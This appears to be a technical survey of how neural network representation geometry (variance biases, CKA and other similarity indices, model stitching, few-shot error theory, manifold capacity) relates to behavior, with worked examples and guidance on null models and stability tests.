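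Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can determine whether exactly one of two digits is 1 by checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate results, so their representations differ, and no linear map turns one into the other. A network may use several such encodings, which spreads the variance over directions that a regression on the final feature does not capture.

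To account for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every combination of the digits relevant to the hard feature. This alone did not close the gap either. The gap disappeared only when they also trained the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then explained slightly more variance.

Features present in 10% of the training inputs had less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, though the networks computed both perfectly. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output tended to have more variance, as did features with more possible values.

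The bias sometimes favors the hard feature. For images of single objects, color, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance in the representations of ordinary convolutional networks, but shape, the hardest, accounted for the most in ResNets. Some small networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) also slightly favored the hard feature. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the bias just by giving complex features more weight.

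The bias also distorts comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, measures the distances between all pairs of inputs in each of two networks and correlates the two sets of distances. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In some cases, two networks that computed the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

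Variance can still influence what a later system learns from a representation. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. *Representation biases* adds that the easy features found by standard analyses do play a causal role, so the main danger is that these analyses give an incomplete account of the network.

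A network with two binary outputs needs only two directions in its last hidden layer, so a statistic that weighted every direction equally, regardless of variance, would mostly measure noise. Interventions only partly remove the bias toward high-variance directions, because researchers usually choose which directions to test with methods that favor high variance.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

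Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how weakly representation and computation can be related in principle. This kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as calculating with the original data.

A toy version for addition uses whole numbers from 0 to 999. To encrypt $x$, the computer chooses a random key $k$ and stores the last three digits of $x+k$. If $y$ is stored with another key $l$, adding the two stored numbers and keeping the last three digits gives an encrypted version of $x+y$, with key $k+l$. With a new random key each time, all 1,000 stored values are equally likely whatever $x$ is, so no statistic or probe could recover $x$ from the stored values alone, yet the computer adds correctly. Full schemes also support multiplication, and the two operations together are enough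 to build any calculation.

Homomorphic encryption shows that a system can compute with information without representing it in a recognizable form. The example does not suggest that trained networks encrypt their concepts. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such computational demands may push both brains and artificial networks toward simpler representations.

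### The same function with different geometry

Ordinary networks have a good deal of this freedom too. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out its extent for two-layer linear networks, where the hidden representation of an input $x$ is $h=W_1x$ and the output is $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged:

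$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x=W_2W_1x$$

But the hidden representation changes from $h$ to $Qh$, as in Cain's experiment with image classifiers. The dot product $h_i^\top h_j$ between the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$ becomes $h_i^\top Q^\top Q h_j$. If the representations span the hidden layer, all the dot products stay the same only when $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

The hidden layer can also carry information that the output ignores, so its geometry can vary further without changing the function the network computes. Conversely, two networks can have the same representation and compute different functions, since changing $W_2$ alone changes the output but not $h$. The running example includes two such networks, whose outputs depend on different coordinates of the same cloud.

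Braun and colleagues showed that the geometry of a network's hidden representations can change without changing its output. They arranged the hidden representations of a linear network in the shape of an elephant while keeping its output the same. They then trained a nonlinear network to recognize handwritten digits and altered its weights until its activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

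Researchers often use linear regression to predict one system's representation from another's, and take accurate predictions as evidence that the two process information similarly. When this method was tested on the linear networks, accuracy depended mainly on how much irrelevant information each representation carried. Whether the two networks computed the same function made only a small difference on average.

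### When the task determines the geometry

The same paper also identifies a condition under which this freedom largely disappears. In a network with one unit per layer, the output is $w_2w_1x$. Suppose the task is to reproduce $x$, which has variance 1, so that $w_1w_2=1$. If random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs each weight independently, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)+\sigma^4$$

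With $w_1=w_2=1$, the first term is $2\sigma^2$. With $w_1=0.01$ and $w_2=100$, it is about $10{,}000\,\sigma^2$, although the two networks are equally accurate without noise. The error is smallest when both weights have size 1, which fixes the variance of the hidden unit at 1.

Noise in the weights also penalizes irrelevant information. A hidden unit with variance $v^2$ and an outgoing weight of zero has no effect on the output, but noise in that weight adds an error of $\sigma^2v^2$. The most robust network therefore leaves such information out.

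Braun and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. With suitably scaled noise, the most robust networks are those that minimize the total squared size of the hidden representations and the output weights. The training data then fully determine the dot products between representations, so the geometry is fixed up to rotation and reflection. They call such representations task-specific. Robustness to input noise does not fix the geometry, because it depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Good performance on new data does not fix it either.

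Networks that minimize the sum of their squared weights, which weight decay encourages, also have task-specific representations. In these networks, variance indicates importance. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each input direction that affects the output has a hidden variance equal to the factor by which the network amplifies it, so twice the amplification means twice the variance.

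This supports geometric analysis of linear networks that meet the condition, but the result does not fully carry over to nonlinear ones. Lampinen and colleagues found that the biases they studied generally persisted with weight decay, even though both features mattered equally for the output. Braun and colleagues expanded trained nonlinear networks without changing their function, such as by adding hidden units that the output ignores. Several of the expanded networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise disturbed their weights, as the linear theory suggests, but Braun and colleagues did not prove that robustness determines the geometry of nonlinear networks.

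### Testing similarity indices against behavior

Indices that compare the representations of two networks have an unusually long record of checks against behavior. The best known is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, researchers compute the dot products between the centered representations of all pairs of inputs. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables. If $A$ and $B$ hold the representations, with one row per input, the formula is

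$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert B^\top A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly scaling either representation leaves it unchanged.

Each principal direction contributes to CKA in proportion to the square of its variance. In the example where the easy feature has 50% of the variance, the hard feature has 5%, and 45 other directions have 1% each, the CKA between the original cloud and a copy without the hard feature is 0.995. If the copy keeps only the easy feature, CKA is still 0.986. Small samples can also inflate CKA. Two unrelated Gaussian clouds in 1,000 dimensions have a CKA of about 0.83 with 200 points and still about 0.09 with 10,000.

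Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how CKA responds to missing information in BERT. They deleted principal components from a layer, starting with those of least variance, and compared the result with the original. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting points. They also trained probes to predict whether a film review was positive. They compared CKA with orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after rotating one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible, and with PWCCA, which is a weighted average of correlations between matched directions.

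| Index | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point | Rank correlation with accuracy loss, deletion test | Rank correlation with accuracy loss, layer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.751 | 0.905 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.870 | 0.829 |

The probe started at 80% accuracy, and chance is 50%, so CKA did not detect the loss of more than half the probe's advantage over chance. Ding and colleagues describe CKA as insensitive to changes outside the ten largest components, although in this last layer the 97% threshold leaves about 23 of 768 components. The probe results also show that sentiment information extends well beyond the highest-variance directions.

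CKA did best at comparing layers at different depths (last column). PWCCA did worst because it exaggerates differences between random starting points. Under PWCCA, the distance between the seventh layers of two separately trained models was greater than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. None of the indices predicted much about accuracy on the hardest tests, which used unusual sentences or corrupted images. For the images, average rank correlations were 0.06 or lower.

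*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended such checks to 24 indices, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether networks whose representations differ more also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four either compare networks that should differ by design, such as some trained on random labels, or compare layers at different depths. No index did consistently well. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for graph networks.

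In a test especially relevant to concepts, Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial cue to the training data that gave away the correct label with varying reliability. They checked whether an index rated networks trained with equally reliable cues as more similar to one another than to the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 for ResNet-18 on photographs but only 0.38 for BERT on film reviews, where the best index reached 0.64. How well CKA detects reliance on different cues therefore depends on the setting.

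Normalization also affected the results. Two Procrustes distances that differ only in whether they rescale the representations scored 0.49 and 0.86 at recognizing BERT models trained on differently randomized labels. Every test except the one that compares layers at different depths used only the final hidden layer, so an index that passes those tests may still do poorly on other layers.

### Model stitching

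Model stitching tests whether one network's representation is usable by another. Researchers connect the first network's early layers to the second network's later layers with a simple map and train only the map. They then compare the combined network's accuracy with that of the second network alone.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues found in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) that image networks with the same architecture but different random starting points could usually be stitched together, using a learned map from one network's representation to the other's, with little loss of accuracy. CKA values varied among the successful combinations, so CKA did not reliably indicate whether one representation could replace another. When they restricted the map to a few directions, they also found that a direction's variance did not directly correspond to how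 much useful information it held.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) offers some support for indices like CKA. It derives an upper bound on the error of a stitched network from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. But a bound based on CKA alone would have to be loose, because in the example above CKA is still 0.995 after the hard feature is gone, and a network that needs only that feature could only guess.

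Stitching can also misjudge similarity. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether it identifies each layer of a network as most similar to itself. When they trained the stitching map to maximize accuracy, as is usual, stitching did so for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer. CKA passed every time. They suspect that the trained map produces activations that happen to yield the right answers but are unlike any the receiving network normally processes.

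Training the map to reproduce the receiving network's own activations avoided this failure. Across separately trained ResNets, the remaining mismatch identified the corresponding layer 92.5% of the time, compared with 96% for CKA and 35% for ordinary stitching. All the methods did much worse on the transformers, where even CKA was right only 35% of the time.

High stitching accuracy also doesn't mean that two networks use the same information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, replaced the first network's activations with clusters of random noise, one for each class. From the fourth block of a ResNet-50 onward, a trained map led the later layers to assign this noise to the intended classes with 100% accuracy, while the intact network classified photographs with 76% accuracy. In another test, they stitched representations of ten classes of photographs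 into the final layer of a birdsong classifier. The combined network classified the photographs with 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for the birdsong classifier on its own task.

Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching succeeds largely because the representations form distinct clusters, and accuracy dropped when they added more noise around each cluster. This dependence on clusters is nearly unavoidable when stitching just before the final layer, because everything after that point is linear and training the map amounts to training a linear probe. Success there shows that the classes are decodable, but the networks may still distinguish them by entirely different properties.

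Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) propose a stricter version in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly like the original. They train the map on these artificial images, using the second network's responses to them as the target, and test the combination on real images. If the second network relies on properties that the first ignores, it will respond differently to the artificial images, and the map will not work on real ones.

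Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this on a network that had learned to identify objects from a colored pixel added to each image. Its deeper layers scored as highly similar to those of a network trained on unaltered images under ordinary stitching. In the stricter test, the similarity quickly fell to chance as the stitching point moved deeper, whereas networks trained on the same images from different starting weights remained more similar. They studied only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that no independent standard of functional similarity exists for judging the method.

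## Geometric measures derived from classification error

Researchers defined most of the statistics above before comparing them with behavior. An alternative is to start with a classification task and derive which properties of the representations determine its error. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) does this for few-shot learning, where a classifier sees only a few labeled examples of each class.

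Their classifier averages the $m$ training examples of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer average. This is the simple probe used on the running example in earlier sections. On image representations, it did about as well as a more sophisticated linear classifier when each class had up to about eight examples.

### The signal-to-noise formula

For new points from class $a$, compared with class $b$, the predicted error is $1-\Phi(\text{SNR}_a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The main terms of the signal-to-noise ratio are

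$$\text{SNR}_a=\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2+(R_b^2/R_a^2-1)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a m}+\dfrac{\lVert\Delta x_0\cdot U_b\rVert^2}{m}+\lVert\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\rVert^2}}$$

$R_a^2$ is the total variance within class $a$, and $\Delta x_0$ is the difference between the two class centers divided by $R_a$. $D_a$ is the participation ratio within class $a$. $U_a$ contains the principal directions of class $a$, each multiplied by the square root of its share of the class's variance.

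The first term in the numerator, the signal, is the squared distance between the centers relative to the spread of the class. The separability ratio and the silhouette score depend mainly on a similar quantity, but here it is only one of several terms.

The second term is a bias against the class with more spread. The average of a few widely scattered points tends to lie far from the true center, so points of that class look farther from their own average than they should. In one example from Sorscher and colleagues, a classifier trained on one image of each of two flowers recognized 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

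In the denominator, $1/(D_a m)$ is noise from estimating the averages. It shrinks with more examples and when a fixed amount of variance is spread over more directions, because random differences then average out. The other two terms measure how much the classes vary along the line between their centers. The last term does not shrink as $m$ grows, because it comes from the new point itself.

### The running example with few labels

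Suppose a new point from class A deviates from its center by $e$, and the estimated averages of A and B deviate from theirs by $u$ and $v$. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the centers, which has length 6. Half the difference between the point's squared distances to the two averages is

$$h=18+\delta\cdot(e-v)+e\cdot(u-v)+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert v\rVert^2-\lVert u\rVert^2\right)$$

The classifier errs when $h$ is negative. The mean of $h$ is 18. Each coordinate of $e$ has variance 1 and each coordinate of $u$ and $v$ has variance $1/m$, so the variance of $h$ is

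$$36+\frac{36}{m}+\frac{2000}{m}+\frac{1000}{m^2}$$

With 1,000 dimensions, $h$ is a sum of many small contributions, so it is close to Gaussian. The error is then about 37% for $m=1$, 21% for $m=5$ and 0.8% for $m=100$.

The shorter formula above gives 29%, 12% and 0.4%, which is too optimistic. Kishida's *A geometric theory of few-shot learning* reviews the full derivation and lists the terms that the shorter formula omits. One of them measures how much the two classes vary along the same directions. Here the classes share all 1,000 directions, so this term is as large as the dimension term and accounts for half of the $2000/m$.

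The next table shows how the error changes with the number of noise coordinates. In ten dimensions the Gaussian approximation is too rough for small $m$, so the ten-dimension column instead shows the error averaged over the possible positions of the class means.

| Examples per class | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions (running example) | 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 37% | 46% |
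| 5 | 0.3% | 21% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.8% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.14% | 0.18% | 0.8% |
| Unlimited | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% |

The concept is equally present in all three columns. Extra noise dimensions raise the number of examples the classifier needs, but not the error it eventually reaches. In the running example, errors in the class averages matter more than the new point's own noise until there are about 57 examples per class. The probe's 21% error with five examples therefore mostly reflects the 999 other coordinates.

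*When predict can also explain (2024)* applies the theory to models of neural activity whose internal variables contain the true ones plus irrelevant noise. It shows that few-shot error rises with the amount of noise, so measuring this error can help researchers choose a model without superfluous variables.

Sorscher and colleagues conclude that, when total variance is held fixed, high-dimensional classes are easier to learn from few examples. The table seems to contradict this because adding noise coordinates also increases the total variance. If the 999 units of noise variance in the running example were instead concentrated in ten directions perpendicular to the line between the centers, the error with 100 examples per class would be about a third instead of 0.8%.

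This concentrated cloud and the ten-dimensional one in the table both have a participation ratio of about 10 within each class, but one is much harder to learn than the running example and the other is much easier. So even for few-shot error, the participation ratio is informative only together with the spread and the distance between centers.

This classifier can fall well short of the best possible accuracy even with unlimited examples. If we add three times the second coordinate to the first, the centers stay where they are, but the variance along the line between them rises from 1 to 10. The nearest-average classifier then has an error of 17%, regardless of the number of examples. A linear classifier that accounts for the covariance can subtract the added noise, and its error is still 0.13%, as the unchanged Mahalanobis distance implies. A high predicted error is therefore not evidence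 that a concept is missing.

### Tests on images, brains and text

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-50 trained to recognize 1,000 categories of photographs. They used the network's final hidden layer to distinguish between every pair of categories in a set of 1,000 that it had never seen. Average accuracy was 92.0% with one example per class and 98.6% with five. An untrained network of the same design reached about 56% with five. The error predicted from the geometry closely matched the observed error across pairs, although real classes are not the ellipsoids that the theory assumes.

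The formula also worked for recordings from 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognizing objects. With five examples, accuracy averaged 84% over pairs of 64 objects. Accuracy improved in similar steps from early to late stages in the monkeys' visual areas and in the networks, but dimension rose and then fell along the networks' layers, while it fell and then rose along the visual areas.

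St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) also analyzed human brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*. They found that variation in accuracy across the visual cortex came from the distance between class centers, while variation across most network layers came from dimension.

In an early test on text, Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (*Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, 2024) applied the theory to few-shot classification of concept categories at various layers of Llama-3-8B. They confirmed that the theory also applies to one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, and they report geometric properties and changes across layers that are specific to language models.

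### Error bounds without a Gaussian assumption

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, replaced the Gaussian approximation with a guarantee. Their central quantity is the variance of a class along the line between two centers, divided by the squared distance between the centers. If this ratio is $\tilde V$ and the centers are known exactly, the nearest-average classifier's error on that class is at most

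$$\frac{4\tilde V}{1+4\tilde V}$$

This bound holds for any distribution, and no better bound is possible from the variance alone. In the running example, $\tilde V$ is 1/36 and the bound is 10%, but the true error is 0.13%. For a finite number of examples, the bound also depends on the total variance. In this example, it does not drop below 50% until there are about 37,000 examples per class, although the actual error is already below 1% with 100 per class.

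The bound is much more useful for the image networks they studied, where it followed the observed error fairly closely in two-class tasks. As they trained networks with four self-supervised methods, which use no labels, the variance ratio along the line between centers fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13. The corresponding ratio for total variance fell only modestly, and in some cases rose for a while. A measure that counts spread in every direction, such as the separability ratio, would have shown little of this improvement.

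### Many classes at once

*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) extended the approach to hundreds of classes and 36 models of images, sound and text. Its classifier scales each class average to length 1, takes the dot product of each scaled average with the representation, and picks the class with the highest dot product.

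They first predicted accuracy by assuming that the variation within a class has no preferred direction, as in the running example. For the largest DINOv3 image model and 1,000 classes, the predicted accuracy was nearly 100%, but the actual accuracy was 85.5%. To find out why, they rotated the points of each class at random around the class's center, which raised accuracy to 100%.

This rotation preserves the distances between class centers and the total variance and participation ratio within each class, so none of these quantities can explain the original errors. The errors arose because classes vary toward the centers of particular rival classes. In the language model Qwen3-32B, the main rivals of "forest" included "park", "garden" and "grass".

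The formula for each class's accuracy uses the variation toward its own center and toward 20 rival classes. Across classes, the correlation between predicted and observed accuracy was 0.951 for DINOv3 and 0.955 for Qwen3-32B, where the task was to identify the next content word in a children's story from 320 candidates.

The researchers fitted one number per model to the observed accuracies, so these are not pure predictions. Without that number, the formula overestimated accuracy for every model, because extreme values were more common in the real data than in a Gaussian distribution. The fitted number correlated at 0.90 with a direct measure of these extremes, which suggests that it corrects for a real property of the data. But to forecast a new model's accuracy, a researcher would need labeled test results or a reliable way to estimate the correction.

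The theory also helps explain why larger models did better. Their variation within classes pointed less toward the strongest competing classes. From the smallest Qwen3 model tested to the largest, accuracy rose from 41% to 57%, even though the average spread within classes, relative to the length of the class average, grew from 1.98 to 2.20. Ranking these two models by how tight their clusters were would put the less accurate one first.

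Avidan and colleagues call their evidence causal, which is correct only for the errors of their own classifier. They rotated the representations and reapplied the classifier, but this does not test how the rest of the network would respond to the rotated representations. A low error in any of these theories, like high probe accuracy, does not show that the network uses the concept. The theories also need labels, and a low error may come from a cue that accompanies the labels, such as the background of a photograph.

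### Manifold capacity

Another line of theory studies how compactly classes can be arranged while a flat boundary can still separate them. Its central measure is manifold capacity, where a "manifold" is the cloud of representations of one class. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy (2025)* describes one way to estimate capacity by projecting the classes onto random subspaces of fewer and fewer dimensions. Classes that remain separable in fewer dimensions have a higher capacity. According to *The Geometry of Prompting (2025)*, capacity depends on the radius and dimension of the classes and on how they are arranged relative to one another.

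Sorscher and colleagues point out that the two theories differ on whether low or high dimension is better. Low-dimensional classes let a network separate a larger number of familiar categories, while high-dimensional classes make new categories easier to learn from few examples. The better dimension therefore depends on the task.

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured capacity while a language model worked through a problem. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning 256 nested true-or-false expressions, which it solved one step at a time in writing. For each step, they grouped the model's representations by whether the correct result was true or false, and computed

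$$\alpha=\frac{2}{N^*}$$

where $N^*$ is the number of random dimensions needed to separate the two groups.

The capacity for a step's result peaked just before the model wrote that result, then fell almost to chance level. It rose again, less sharply, when a later step needed the result. This second rise also occurred when the prompt made the model omit earlier results from its written working, so preparation for writing them down does not fully explain it. A natural-language task about applicants' eligibility produced the same pattern.

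Linear probe accuracy stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two steps, although capacity had already collapsed. Chun, Polo and Chung propose that a probe detects information the model has retained, while high capacity indicates information that is ready for use. They suggest that the model moves a finished result out of the directions it uses for computation.

More simply, capacity can collapse because unrelated variation has grown, even if the representation of the concept itself has not changed. For 200 points from the running example, standard results on random projections give an $N^*$ of about 68, compared with 100 for shuffled labels. With 10,000 dimensions instead of 1,000, $N^*$ is about 95, so capacity is barely above chance. Yet a nearest-average classifier trained on the same 200 points is still right 88% of the time. New information may reduce capacity in this way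 when a model moves on to the next step.

Measuring capacity requires no training, so it avoids arbitrary choices about a probe's settings. But capacity describes how separable the labeled sample is, not how accurately a classifier would label new inputs, and its value depends on the number of points. The timing of the peaks makes it plausible that the model uses the information then. Researchers could test this by swapping a step's result between two problems, once at a peak and again after the collapse, and comparing the effects on the model's later answers.

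## How to test a geometric statistic against behavior

Manifold capacity and the few-shot formula start from a classification task, so they are already connected to error. For effective rank, coding rate, Hausdorff distance and most other statistics, researchers have to establish that connection by experiment. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and each helps avoid a different mistake.

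### State the claim

Researchers can interpret a low effective rank as noise removal and a high one as richness, so they should write down their claim before they see the value. The claim should specify the labels, inputs, layer, normalization, expected direction of change, predicted behavior, and the result that would count against it.

A single word often doesn't define a concept well enough. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety. Each direction is the average representation of stories that express the concept minus that of stories that express its opposite. They treat each direction as a measure of the pair, not of the concept alone, because a different opposite can give a different direction. For example, the direction for courage versus cowardice may differ from the one for courage versus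 recklessness.

It also helps to score each claim separately. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studies hierarchies such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. One score measures how often a linear method recovers an item's parent from the model's representation, and another measures how often the directions found this way can change the model's answer. For organisms in Qwen3-14B, the first score was 0.80 and the second only 0.12, a gap that a combined score would have hidden.

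### Compare the value with null models

Many statistics take impressive values on data without the claimed structure. A permutation test checks for this by shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the statistic each time. If $b$ of $m$ shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the estimated probability of such a value by chance is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

In the running example with 100 points per class, shuffling the labels gives a centroid distance of about 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The actual distance is about 7.5, far larger than chance would produce.

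The shuffled analysis has to redo every choice the researchers made with the real labels. If they picked the best of 32 layers, they must also pick the best of 32 for each shuffle. If many tokens come from the same text, they should shuffle labels between texts, because tokens from one text resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Shuffling labels can't expose a pattern that the method produces for every concept. Kiho Park and colleagues, who proposed the causal inner product, later reported that the language model Gemma-2B represents hierarchies with right angles. For example, after whitening, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They also reported that categories such as mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

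In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, critics ran the original code on made-up categories of unrelated words and found the same right angles and polytopes. They found them again after replacing the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

The critics attribute the right angles to whitening, which pushes the vectors of different words toward being perpendicular. With at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make them exactly perpendicular and equally long. Suppose they have length 1, a parent category contains $P$ words, and a child category contains $C$ of those words. If $m_P$ and $m_C$ are the averages of the two sets of word vectors, then

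$$m_P\cdot(m_C-m_P)=\frac{C}{PC}-\frac{P}{P^2}=0$$

The right angle follows from the nesting of the word lists, whatever the words mean. (The critics' worked example adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, which doesn't give a right angle here.) Gemma-2B has many more words than dimensions (2,048), so the equation holds only approximately. But in that many dimensions, unrelated directions typically have an absolute cosine of only about 0.02.

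In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, one of the original researchers agreed that the first experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. Pairing a category with a randomly chosen parent did not give right angles, so high dimension alone can't explain them. Shuffling the vectors among the words preserved the right angles, as the equation predicts. When the team then broke the nesting by estimating parent and child vectors from separately chosen words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

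The new controls therefore support a narrower claim that the original evidence could not have established: the right angles depend partly on what the words mean. They provide less support for the claim about polytopes, because a few random points in 2,048 dimensions nearly always form a polytope, so finding one is not informative. A commenter who drew words at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got polytopes, but their corners were closer to the center than those for animals, so a polytope's size may be informative.

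The two sides also disagreed about "joy" and "sadness", whose representations were perpendicular instead of opposite. The critics saw this as a flaw in the method, while the original team argued that some contexts make both words likely. A null model can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what geometry opposites should have.

Random concepts also provide the baseline for a score, and that baseline may not be zero. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) scored how much a direction lies along the principal directions in which a model's output vectors vary most. The score is zero if the direction is spread over the principal directions in proportion to their variance. A random direction is spread evenly over them, so its score is negative. In four models, the differences between the output vectors of 1,000 random token pairs averaged about −0.10,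 while pairs that express a concept, such as male and female, averaged about +0.07. The concept pairs therefore scored about 0.17 above the random baseline, more than twice their distance from zero.

For directions computed from internal activations, the same paper cites negative scores in all 17 models as evidence that concepts avoid the high-variance directions. But random directions also scored between −0.16 and −0.21 in the nine Qwen models, so a negative score alone doesn't show avoidance. In Qwen3-0.6B, concepts scored −0.22 and random directions −0.17. On a related measure, which the paper does compare with random directions, two Llama models and OLMoE showed no such tendency. The finding seems to hold for most of the 17 models, but not all.

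An untrained network shows how much of the geometry comes from the inputs and the architecture rather than from learning. For example, Lampinen and colleagues could already decode the easy feature before training.

### Check stability across samples

A result can beat every null model and still change when researchers collect new data. To check its stability, they can run a split-half test, in which they divide the inputs at random, repeat the analysis on each half and compare the results.

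Vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues computed from only eight stories for each side of a concept classified new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 in the three models shown. AUROC is the probability that a story with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. But two vectors for the same concept, each from a different set of eight stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, AUROC was at least 0.985 and the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. Vectors from two halves of the full set of 1,000 stories per side had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995.

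The running example shows why classification becomes reliable first. The difference between the true class averages has a squared length of 36. With $n$ points per class, sampling noise adds $2000/n$ to this on average, so two independent estimates have a typical cosine of about

$$\frac{36}{36+2000/n}$$

| Points per class | Accuracy of the simple probe | Cosine between two independent estimates |
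|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 99.2% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.95 |

The noise is spread over 1,000 directions and mostly cancels when the probe scores a new point, but all of it affects the comparison between two vectors. A curve of the same form, fitted to the results for eight stories, predicts about 0.92 for 128 stories, which agrees with the measured range.

Claims about angles between concepts therefore need much more data than claims about decoding. If two concepts had the same true direction, vectors based on eight stories each would have a cosine of only about 0.4, and a researcher might conclude that the concepts were largely distinct. Researchers can approximately correct this underestimate by dividing the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two concepts' split-half cosines. The correction requires that the halves be as large as the samples behind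 the observed cosine and that the errors be independent.

Splitting the data doesn't reveal errors that both halves share. Language models wrote all the stories, so if they tended to describe honest characters in a calmer tone, the honesty vector computed from either half would partly measure calmness.

### Test on new inputs and new concepts

Researchers can find shared errors by withholding a whole group of inputs. Scherbakov and colleagues left out one of five languages, one of ten genres or one of two story-writing models when extracting vectors, then classified stories from the missing group. The median AUROC stayed above 0.99 in every case. The vectors are therefore unlikely to depend on one writer's habits, although both writers are language models that followed the same instructions.

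The result of a test can depend on which data researchers withhold and at which stage. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) used three separate sets of data: one to find the directions that encode a concept, one to train a probe, and one to test the probe. They examined LEACE, which erases a concept by removing the directions correlated with its labels. LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can recover the concept from the data used to compute the erasure. But on new speech data, probes recovered a substantial amount of the information LEACE was meant to erase. Earlier studies that used the same data to compute the erasure and to evaluate it could not have detected this.

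New concepts are a harder test than new examples of the same concepts. In the speech model HuBERT, Naowarat and colleagues used recordings of 40 people to find a 40-dimensional subspace (a set of directions) for speaker identity. It worked almost perfectly for those 40 people but poorly for 40 others. Using 1,172 speakers helped only a little, while performance improved steadily as they allowed more dimensions, up to 700.

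Sakata and colleagues also tested whether their method works on new concepts. For places, they learned a linear map from the representations of children to those of their parents in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested it on Asia and Africa. Averaged over five domains, such maps recovered the right parent for 75% of test items in Llama-3.1-8B. When they randomly shuffled the parents within the same level of the hierarchy, accuracy was below 2% in all four models, so the maps had learned more than the difference between cities and countries. Although the map generalizes, the test doesn't show that one fixed direction does, because computing a direction for a new parent such as Japan still requires prompts that name Japan.

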